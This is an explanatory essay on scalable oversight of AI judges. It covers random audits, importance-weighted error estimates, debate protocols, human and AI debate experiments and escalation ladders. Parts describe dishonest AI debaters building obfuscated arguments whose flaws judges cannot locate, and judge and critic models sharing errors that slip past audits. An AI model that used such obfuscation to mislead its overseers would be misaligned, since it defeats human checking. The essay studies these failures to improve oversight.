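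Reviewers of confident verdicts should therefore record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and they need to find out later whether they were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants persuaded people who received no feedback 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 48% of the time when arguing for false ones. People who did receive feedback relied less on unhelpful written hints over the first few trials, from 29% down to 4%, while their reliance on helpful hints stayed at around 30%. The company could provide such feedback by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows.

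### What a random audit can establish

The company can draw a random audit only from the 9,000 confident verdicts, as long as each has an equal chance of selection. The company doesn't need to know in advance what kind of mistake the judge makes, which is the main advantage over reviewing cases that look suspicious.

Suppose a share p of the confident verdicts is wrong. The chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

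p ≈ 3/n

If 100 random checks find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the 9,000 confident verdicts are wrong, or 270 verdicts. After 300 checks without an error, the limit falls to about 1%, or 90 verdicts. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The company would need 3,000 clean checks, six times its budget, to bring the limit down to 0.1%. So a random audit is good at detecting common errors but can't easily rule out rare ones. If 1% of confident verdicts share a flaw, 100 checks have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but if 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%. The company should review every case where a single error could be a disaster, such as any command that deletes data, however confident the classifier is.

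Reviewers' mistakes also matter more here than among close cases. Suppose people review 250 confident verdicts, of which 5 are wrong, and each review is right 90% of the time. They will reject 4 or 5 of the wrong verdicts, but also about 25 of the 245 right ones. The judge would seem to be wrong nearly 12% of the time instead of 2%, and replacing its verdicts with the reviewers' would make them less accurate. Before changing anything, the company should recheck the 29 or so disagreements more carefully.

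A second check won't reveal errors that every reviewer misses. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's outputs can be misled into thinking it has improved. The limit of 3/n therefore applies only to errors that the reviewers can recognize.

### Estimating from an uneven sample

The company may want both to correct as many errors as possible and to know how many remain. Suppose it splits its budget equally, reviewing 250 unsure verdicts and 250 confident ones, and finds 100 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. That means 21% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. The judge's overall error rate is much lower, because the company reviewed 1 in 4 of the unsure verdicts but only 1 in 36 of the confident ones, so unsure verdicts are overrepresented in the sample.

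The usual correction, which *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, is the weighting by chance of review that Angelopoulos and colleagues also use. An error among the unsure verdicts then counts as 4 errors, and one among the confident verdicts counts as 36:

100 × 4 + 5 × 36 = 580 errors, or 5.8% of 10,000

This total is correct, but a real audit wouldn't match it so exactly. With 5 errors in 250 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among confident verdicts runs from about 0.7% to 4.6%, or about 60 to 410 errors.

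The same weights can correct the win rate the company wanted from its judge. Zrnic and Candès (2024) show in *Active Statistical Inference* that people can review more of the cases the AI is unsure about without biasing the estimate, even if the AI's confidence is misleading, provided every case has some chance of review. When all the chances are equal, their method reduces to an earlier one, prediction-powered inference.

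An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If each verdict is simply a win or a loss for the new chatbot, and only these 10,000 questions matter, Zrnic and Candès's formula for the variance reduces to

variance = (1/10,000²) × the sum, over all wrong verdicts, of (1/chance of review − 1)

With the equal split, each of the 400 unsure errors adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the sum, and each of the 180 confident errors adds 36 − 1 = 35. The square root of the total, 7,500, is about 87, so the standard error of the win rate is 87 verdicts in 10,000, or 0.87 percentage points. The confident errors cause most of this imprecision, although there are fewer of them.

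### How to divide 500 reviews

The best division depends on whether the company wants to correct errors or estimate the win rate. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes:

| Unsure verdicts reviewed | Confident verdicts reviewed | Errors found | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 200 | No unbiased estimate |
| 400 | 100 | 162 | 1.29 points |
| 250 | 250 | 105 | 0.87 points |
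| 166 | 334 | 73 | 0.82 points |
| 50 | 450 | 29 | 1.05 points |

The last row shows what a random sample of all 10,000 verdicts would look like on average. The row above it gives the most precise estimate, with two-thirds of the reviews going to confident verdicts. Confident verdicts get most of the reviews in that row because there are nine times as many of them, even though each unsure verdict is still more likely to be reviewed.

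Under the rule behind that division, from Li and colleagues, the chance of review should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For win-or-lose verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance that the verdict is wrong. An unsure verdict here is 20 times as likely to be wrong as a confident one, so it should be about 4.5 times as likely to get a review. Making it 20 times as likely to get one would send 345 reviews to the unsure verdicts and 155 to the confident ones, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a random sample.

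The rule needs error rates that the company can only guess before the audit. If the company believed that confident verdicts were almost never wrong, it might review only 18 of them. Each error it found among those 18 would count as 500, and the standard error would be 3 points, nearly three times that of a random sample. Li and colleagues show the problem with survey data on a US presidential candidate's approval rating. When they trained a prediction model on too little data, choosing whom to survey by the model's uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than choosing people at random.

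Their remedy is to mix the two methods:

chance of review = (1 − ρ) × chance based on uncertainty + ρ × equal chance for every case

They estimate the best ρ, a number between 0 and 1, from data on the model's errors, and allow for those data being misleading. In the survey example, the mixture was more precise than either method alone. Even an untuned mixture, with ρ = 0.5, would have the company review 234 confident verdicts instead of the planned 18, and would reduce the standard error from 3 points to 0.89.

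If the main aim is to correct errors, checking 400 unsure and 100 confident verdicts is probably a better division. This corrects about 38 fewer errors than checking only unsure verdicts, but it gives a fairly reliable warning if the judge is much worse than the company thought. Suppose the company investigates if five or more of the 100 confident verdicts it checks are wrong. There is only about a 5% chance of a false alarm if 2% of all confident verdicts are wrong, and about a 98% chance of an alarm if 10% are wrong.

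Even if 10% of confident verdicts were wrong, a review would still be four times as likely to find an error among the unsure ones. So unless errors in confident verdicts do more harm, the company should respond to the alarm by looking for what those errors have in common, rather than spending its remaining reviews on confident verdicts one by one. If most of the errors favour the longer answer, the company can change the judge's instructions and rerun it on all 9,000 verdicts, which could correct hundreds of errors.

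The pattern may also show where people are needed. In one of Xu and colleagues' fact-finding datasets, the 12 questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong could all be answered with a single search. GPT-5-mini did better on questions that required several facts in sequence. A company that found such a pattern could send a larger share of the simple lookups to people, including those its judge was confident about.

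## Can debate settle comparisons that a judge cannot?

If the company pays a reviewer to spend five minutes on a flawed proof whose algebra they can't follow, it gets only a guess. Debate is a way to make the reviewer's question easier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

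### Narrowing a dispute to one point

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library (code that somebody else wrote). The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up one version number, without having read the program.

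At the start, that person might have had no idea whether the change was correct. The case was close because there was too much code to read, and the debate removed the need to read it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate a judge has to look at. They call the smallest sufficient number of bits the debate query complexity. Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a calculation has s steps, each of which combines two earlier results. Alice, one of the debaters, writes down the result of every step. Bob, the other, either accepts her answer or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits: Alice's result for the step and the two results it combines. So

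bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Twenty of them identify which step to check, and the judge only has to check that one. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong too, and Bob can point to it. If her answer and all her steps are right, there is no error for him to point to.

They prove that the judge never needs many more bits than this for any problem that debate can solve efficiently. The number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These problems include roughly every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can manage with much fewer bits.

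At that rate, the company would accomplish a great deal with its 500 reviews. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. It also assumes that each check has a definite answer, which the judge gets right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many checks a judge needs when the debaters have limited power or when a check calls for a human value judgment. Counting bits also doesn't measure the judge's time, since checking one step of a calculation may take a second, while checking one step of a legal argument could take an afternoon.

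### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They call this the obfuscated argument problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. In a slightly tightened version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factor by asking about different values of X to narrow the range.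 The honest debater can therefore only reply that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for a prime. As far as they could tell, though, a dishonest debater could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg. These arguments were hard to tell from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps and errors are independent, the chance that all the steps hold is 37%. If just one step is wrong, a judge who checks one at random will miss the error 99 times out of 100.

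So a debate over a case the judge can't decide can end at a step the judge can't decide either. One debater says the step is almost certainly true, the other says there is a small chance it is false, and the judge can't tell who is right.

The 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob might give each half of the factoring argument a 50% chance. Alice can't show that either figure is too low unless she knows where the factor is, so Bob wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

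An honest Bob provably wins on average against false claims, using about as much computing power as Alice. But an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. Alice can't find a stable argument for some true conclusions, so the protocol rejects them along with the false ones. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. According to the corrected version, from July 2026, the protocol mitigates the problem of obfuscated arguments.

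### What checking costs without a known flaw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many human checks arguments of this kind need. Suppose a claim about statistics counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which, because a paper drawn at random from the 66 has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her, and ten such draws have about a 95% chance.

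Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. If just one of those 50 is wrong, she loses her majority, but checking one at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, in which case Alice loses.

They measure sensitivity with a number ρ (its full name is fractional block sensitivity), which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If a false argument has d levels, with each smaller claim resting on smaller ones still, then

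chance that one run of the debate exposes it ≥ 1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Each run ends with one question to a person, so raising that chance to 95% could take about 190 questions. The whole argument contains about 970,000 questions if each claim rests on 99 others, but a single comparison would still use more than a third of the company's budget. In training, one run might be enough, because a debater that loses one time in 64 when it lies still does slightly worse than one that never lies.

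They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions, even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest assistant. This doesn't contradict the figure of 23 bits, which applied to a case where Bob could find the wrong step himself and a person had only to confirm it. Here, nobody knows where the error is, so people have to find it by checking.

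This method is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. In a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. One human check may be enough if a debater can find the sign error in one of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts, but if neither debater can, the argument is about as sensitive as it could be.

Debate may also work poorly when two answers really are nearly equal. If the reasons for preferring one answer barely outweigh the reasons against, the argument resembles the one with 50 papers out of 99, and Bob can have it rejected. Arguments are easy to check when the evidence strongly favors one answer, even if the judge can't see that it does. So the theory supports using debate to reveal large differences that a judge has missed, but gives little reason to use it when the difference is small.

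All these proofs treat human judgment as an oracle that gives a fixed answer to any question and is right by definition. Real judges get tired, misread things and are swayed by confident writing, so experiments are needed to find out whether debate helps them.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them before concluding that they weren't viable. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate groups, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with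 three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the wider subject, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Among the 92 people who judged alone after a debate about their pair, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people judged after a consultancy, where they could question a single AI that argued for one answer, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

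Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and finished about nine points ahead. A final gap that size between groups this small could be chance. People with a false belief about the wider subject improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

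Another 89 people read a debate about one pair and then judged a different pair on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing, so it's unclear whether they learned anything they could apply to other pairs.

If debate were especially good for close cases, people who were unsure beforehand should gain more from it. They did gain 3.8 to 4.6 points more than confident people, depending on where Carro and colleagues set the cutoff between the two groups, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

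People's confidence after the debate was more useful. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were right, counting both people who judged alone and those who later discussed the question in groups. Accuracy rose to 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. The company could accept the confident verdicts and pass the others on, but about a quarter of those it accepted would be wrong.

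Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined each group's verdicts. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident votes got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method. In the experiments these groups were drawn from, individuals were right 54% to 63% of the time after a debate, so most of the gain probably came from the debates rather than the voting.

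Discussion did not significantly change accuracy. In one condition, small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% with the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, although their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The accuracy of people who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%.

### The effect of confidence beforehand

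A larger experiment gives better evidence on unsure judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources, and participants could question them over three rounds. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

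Rahman and colleagues divided the results by how confident people were before the exchange. They report the final accuracy of each group and how often people switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, from which we can work out the starting accuracy:

| Confidence beforehand | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | about 57% | 76.7% | about 49% | 56.4% |
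| Moderate (40–70%) | about 56% | 66.7% | about 55% | 56.3% |
| Strong (70–100%) | about 70% | 70.7% | about 68% | 63.4% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 20 points among people with low confidence, 11 among those with moderate confidence, and hardly at all among those with strong confidence. We would expect this pattern if debate worked best on close cases. But the 20-point lead over consultancy in the top row overstates the difference between the two methods, because the debate group started about eight points ahead.

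Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that it led fewer people to abandon a correct answer. Among people with low confidence who were right to begin with, 11.8% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 40.7% after a consultancy. Those who began with the wrong answer corrected it 61.5% of the time after a debate and 53.6% after a consultancy, a difference that was not significant. An unsure person will often follow whichever AI they hear, and in a debate they also hear the other side.

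The low-confidence group was small. Its percentages are consistent with as few as 30 debates, and each participant judged several claims. Both experiments sorted cases by the person's own confidence, whereas the company would sort them by its AI judge's confidence. A reviewer may have a firm opinion about a case the AI judge is unsure of, and debate seems to do little for people with firm opinions.

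Debates also take longer than unaided reviews. Each of Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the company's 42 hours would be enough for about 230 debates instead of 500 reviews. If a debate raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over an unaided review, the 230 debates would produce about 46 more correct verdicts on those cases. Whether that is better than reviewing another 270 cases depends on how many errors the unaided reviewers would correct in them.

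### AI judges and the value of one objection

The company could save its reviewers' time by letting an AI judge decide the debates. Carro and colleagues tested this with more than 75,000 AI verdicts, with mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

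Most of these judges already knew many of the facts, so the researchers also told some of them to start from a true or a false belief. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%), but it tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever belief it had started with. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only when seven judges came from a mix of models and had different personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. All these models are well behind today's strongest, and a judge told to hold a false belief may not behave like one that actually holds it.

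*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of why some AI judges benefit from debate and others don't. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the debates, the judge also read a response from a critic, another copy of the stronger model, which said whether it agreed and why. The consultancies had no critic.

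They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also examined transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right, to see how often it had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
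|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

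(With simpler instructions, the gain in the top row was 7.3 points.)

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and tended to summarize what it said. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference came from the critic's accuracy, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability. But it makes sense that accuracy and checking would both matter, since a judge gains nothing from a critic that knows no more than it does, and can't tell a good objection from a bad one without checking.

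Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals in the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, using two consultants instead of one to match the extra computing did not produce the same gain. The critic seems to have helped by giving the judge something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail. In the three successful pairings, the judge also became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer.

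Letting the critic agree with an answer may also matter. Jain and colleagues showed their raters a one-turn debate, which did not help. One model wrote the case for both verdicts, so raters could learn nothing from the presence of an objection. If a critic objects only when it judges the answer wrong, the objection itself gives the judge information, apart from the argument it contains.

Other designs don't have AI systems compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion requires a capable judge, and proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler claims that a weaker judge can verify. This could work well for close cases, provided the systems don't agree on a mistake.

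### Should debate be kept for close cases?

Rahman and colleagues' results give a fair reason to spend people's time on debates about cases they are unsure of, because debates did little for people who had already made up their minds. But for debate to help with a close case, there also has to be a fact or a step that a person can check, and a debater able to find it. True near-ties and disagreements about values usually have no such fact or step.

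There is less reason to restrict AI critics to close cases, since a single critique uses no human time. The company could have a critic examine all 10,000 of its judge's verdicts. Suppose, as before, that 400 of the 1,000 unsure verdicts and 180 of the 9,000 confident ones are wrong. Suppose also that the critic objects to 80% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones. It would object to 350 unsure verdicts, 320 of them wrong, and to 585 confident ones, 144 of them wrong. If reviewers checked all 350 of the unsure verdicts it objected to and 150 of the confident ones, they would find about 357 errors, compared with 200 if they reviewed 500 unsure verdicts without the critic.

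This critic is no more accurate overall than the judge. It helps because it makes different mistakes, but in practice it might make the same ones. If the critic had learned the same falsehoods as the judge and objected to only 10% of the wrong confident verdicts, about one in 25 of its objections to confident verdicts would be right. That is only twice the error rate in a random sample of those verdicts, so the company would still need random audits to find the errors the judge and critic share.

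Debaters' stated confidence is easy to collect but a poor guide to when a person should step in. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten language models and privately asked each model after every round how likely it was to win. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average about 50%. But the models' average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening round to 83.3% at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50% to 57%.

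These were models from early 2025, and a debater can expect to win without believing that it is right. But that is also a reason not to use its confidence to decide which cases people review, because a debater can expect to win with a persuasive case for a false answer. If the company had waited for these debaters to express doubt, it would have sent people very few cases, and fewer as the debates went on. It would do better to rely on an independent critic's objections and the judge's confidence after hearing both sides.

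## When should a hard case go to a stronger judge or an expert?

Debate can't settle a case if no debater can find a point that the reviewer is able to check. The company might then need to pass the case to a better reviewer, which is called escalation. It could arrange its evaluators as a ladder. A cheap AI judge reviews all 10,000 comparisons, a stronger AI judge reviews those where the cheap one has low confidence, a lay reviewer takes those that are still unclear, and a domain expert takes the last few. Every step below the top needs a confidence threshold below which the case moves up.

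### What justifies each step

If all errors cost the same, a step up is worth its price when

gain in accuracy on the cases sent up × cost of an error > price of the next evaluator

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, give figures for the first step. Jev is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 costs about $12. On 1,106 of 4,850 benchmark cases, Jev's confidence was below 90%. Jev was right on 67.7% of these and GPT-6 on 75.0%. The other rows of this table use invented figures:

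| Step up | Price per case | Gain in accuracy | Smallest error cost that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev to GPT-6 | $0.012 | 7.3 points | $0.17 |
| GPT-6 to a lay reviewer | $2.50 | 5 points | $50 |
| Lay reviewer to an expert | $50 | 20 points | $250 |

On the 3,744 cases where Jev was confident, it was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 was right 94.4% of the time, so escalating them would not have improved accuracy. Using GPT-6 only for the doubtful cases gave 90.2% accuracy overall, against 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, at a third of the price. Spending the same money on sending randomly chosen cases to GPT-6 gave 89.0%.

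The gain can also be negative. In the routing experiment on safety tasks, majorities of the public were much less accurate than GPT-5-mini. When lay reviewers are that much less accurate than the AI judge, the company should send cases straight from the judge to an expert.

### Setting thresholds on labelled cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a threshold that guarantees a given rate of agreement with people. Suppose the company wants 85% agreement and accepts a 10% chance of missing that target. People and the AI judge both label the same 500 comparisons. Starting with the strictest threshold, the company counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, with 90% confidence. It keeps lowering the threshold and repeating the calculation as long as that limit stays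 at or below 15%.

Suppose the judge has at least 90% confidence in 200 verdicts and disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10% and its upper limit is about 13%, so the 90% threshold is acceptable. Lowering the threshold to 80% gives 300 verdicts and 40 disagreements. The observed rate of 13.3% seems acceptable, but the upper limit of about 16% is too high, so the company keeps the 90% threshold.

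The extra caution makes a big difference. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of real chatbot comparisons. When they trusted the observed rate and used GPT-4 as the only judge, they met an 85% target in 54% of the splits. Their method, which escalates through three judges, from the small Mistral-7B up to GPT-4, met it in 91%. It gave a verdict on 63% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 supplied fewer than a fifth of those verdicts.

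The other 37% got no verdict, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee is also about agreement with the people who supplied the labels, who can be wrong. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 fact-checking cases on which both Jev and GPT-6 contradicted the benchmark's label. In 24 of them, the evidence did not support the label.

Later methods extend the idea. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted verdicts on pairs of answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second threshold, so that uncertain cases go through another mode of evaluation before the judge abstains. This leaves fewer cases without a verdict and keeps the guarantee. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sends uncertain pairs to people. Its guarantee holds only if the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly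 that they come from the same mixture. If the company sets its threshold on everyday questions and lawyers then start using the chatbot, the guarantee no longer applies. A milder change may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, they still met their targets more than 90% of the time.

Labelling 500 comparisons would use the company's whole budget, although it could reuse the threshold for later batches. Li and colleagues use about 100 labels for each kind of task to compare the ladder with GPT-6 alone. They choose the cheapest threshold at which a pessimistic estimate of the loss in accuracy is at most two points. On one set of 100 cases, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3, so they raised the threshold to 95%, which lost none. In a live test on 570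 new comparisons, the ladder matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the cases and saved only a quarter of the cost.

The right threshold varies a lot between tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, Jev had to escalate none of the ordinary preference comparisons, 11% of fact checks, and 90% of comparisons on a hard test of reasoning, mathematics and code. A single threshold would either waste money on the preference comparisons or let errors through on the hard test.

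The company shouldn't let the judge decide when to escalate. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) let Jev hand questions to a stronger model. Jev almost never did, although its confidence predicted its errors well. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) told language models how accurate their predictions were and let them choose whether to act or escalate. Their implicit accuracy thresholds for acting differed widely, and four of the models preferred to escalate even at about 90% accuracy.

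### Escalating unfamiliar cases

Low confidence may mean only that two answers are about equally good, and then a stronger judge has little to add. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, therefore escalate by unfamiliarity instead. They trained a reward model on about 6,800 human preference pairs and used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the stronger judge. For each pair of answers, the reward model computes a raw score g for how much better the first answer is, and an uncertainty u:

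margin = g / u, where u = √(1 + λv)

Here v measures how little information the training data contain about pairs like this one, and λ is a constant. If raters split evenly on a familiar kind of pair, g is near zero but u is small, so the pair stays with the reward model. A pair unlike anything in the training data has a large u and goes to DeepSeek-R1, even if g is large. Xu and colleagues treat u as the reducible part of the uncertainty.

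They tested this on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. The reward model alone was right on 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.3%. Escalating the 719 most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, while escalating 719 random ones raised it to 88.2%, a difference of 2.4 points. But DeepSeek-R1 took longer over the uncertain comparisons. In the roughly 540 seconds it needed for those 719, it could judge 1,270 random ones, which raised accuracy to 89.1%. Escalating the uncertain comparisons was therefore 1.5 points better for the same judging time.

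The gain was larger on RM-Bench, a test designed to exploit reward models' bias toward style. Escalating 44% of its comparisons raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while escalating the same number at random raised it to 77.1%.

Better verdicts made only a small difference to the chatbot trained on them. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 prompts, sending roughly 18% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5% when they chose those comparisons by uncertainty, 26.0% when they chose at random, and 25.4% without DeepSeek-R1. Differences this small could be chance. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 29.8%, 28.5% and 28.1%, but these scores are probably noisy, because two other runs that sent randomly chosen comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the run without it. The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliarity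 helps to find a reward model's errors, but it only weakly supports the claim that correcting them greatly improves the final model.

### Disagreement as a trigger

An AI judge's confidence can't reveal a mistake the judge is sure about, but disagreement with a second AI might. If two AIs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, however confident they are. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses both disagreement and confidence to decide which cases to escalate through a series of stages, ending with human review.

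*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared a model's own uncertainty about its answer with how improbable each piece of that answer was according to a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the second model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. For one pair of models, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50, so the second model's probabilities worked well where the first model's uncertainty was no better than chance.

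Disagreement between models was not always better than a measure of the answering model's own uncertainty. Qwen-7B's reaction to Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for a measure of Llama's own uncertainty. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to today's judges.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tested an AI judge on 620 hard exam questions where two stronger AI advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. Without help, the judge was right on only 19.6% of the questions. It was right on 49.2% after the advisers debated, and on 62.1% when they instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds.

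Always siding with the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% without any discussion. But discussion did more than lead the judge to side with the stronger adviser. When the researchers balanced the questions so that each adviser was right on about half, the judge still averaged 59% after a discussion, compared with 42% after a debate.

A company that escalates cases when its advisers disagree should record the disagreement before the advisers talk. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers still disagreed at the end on only 12 of 619 questions, yet the judge got about 230 wrong. If people had reviewed only those 12 questions, they would have missed more than 200 errors.

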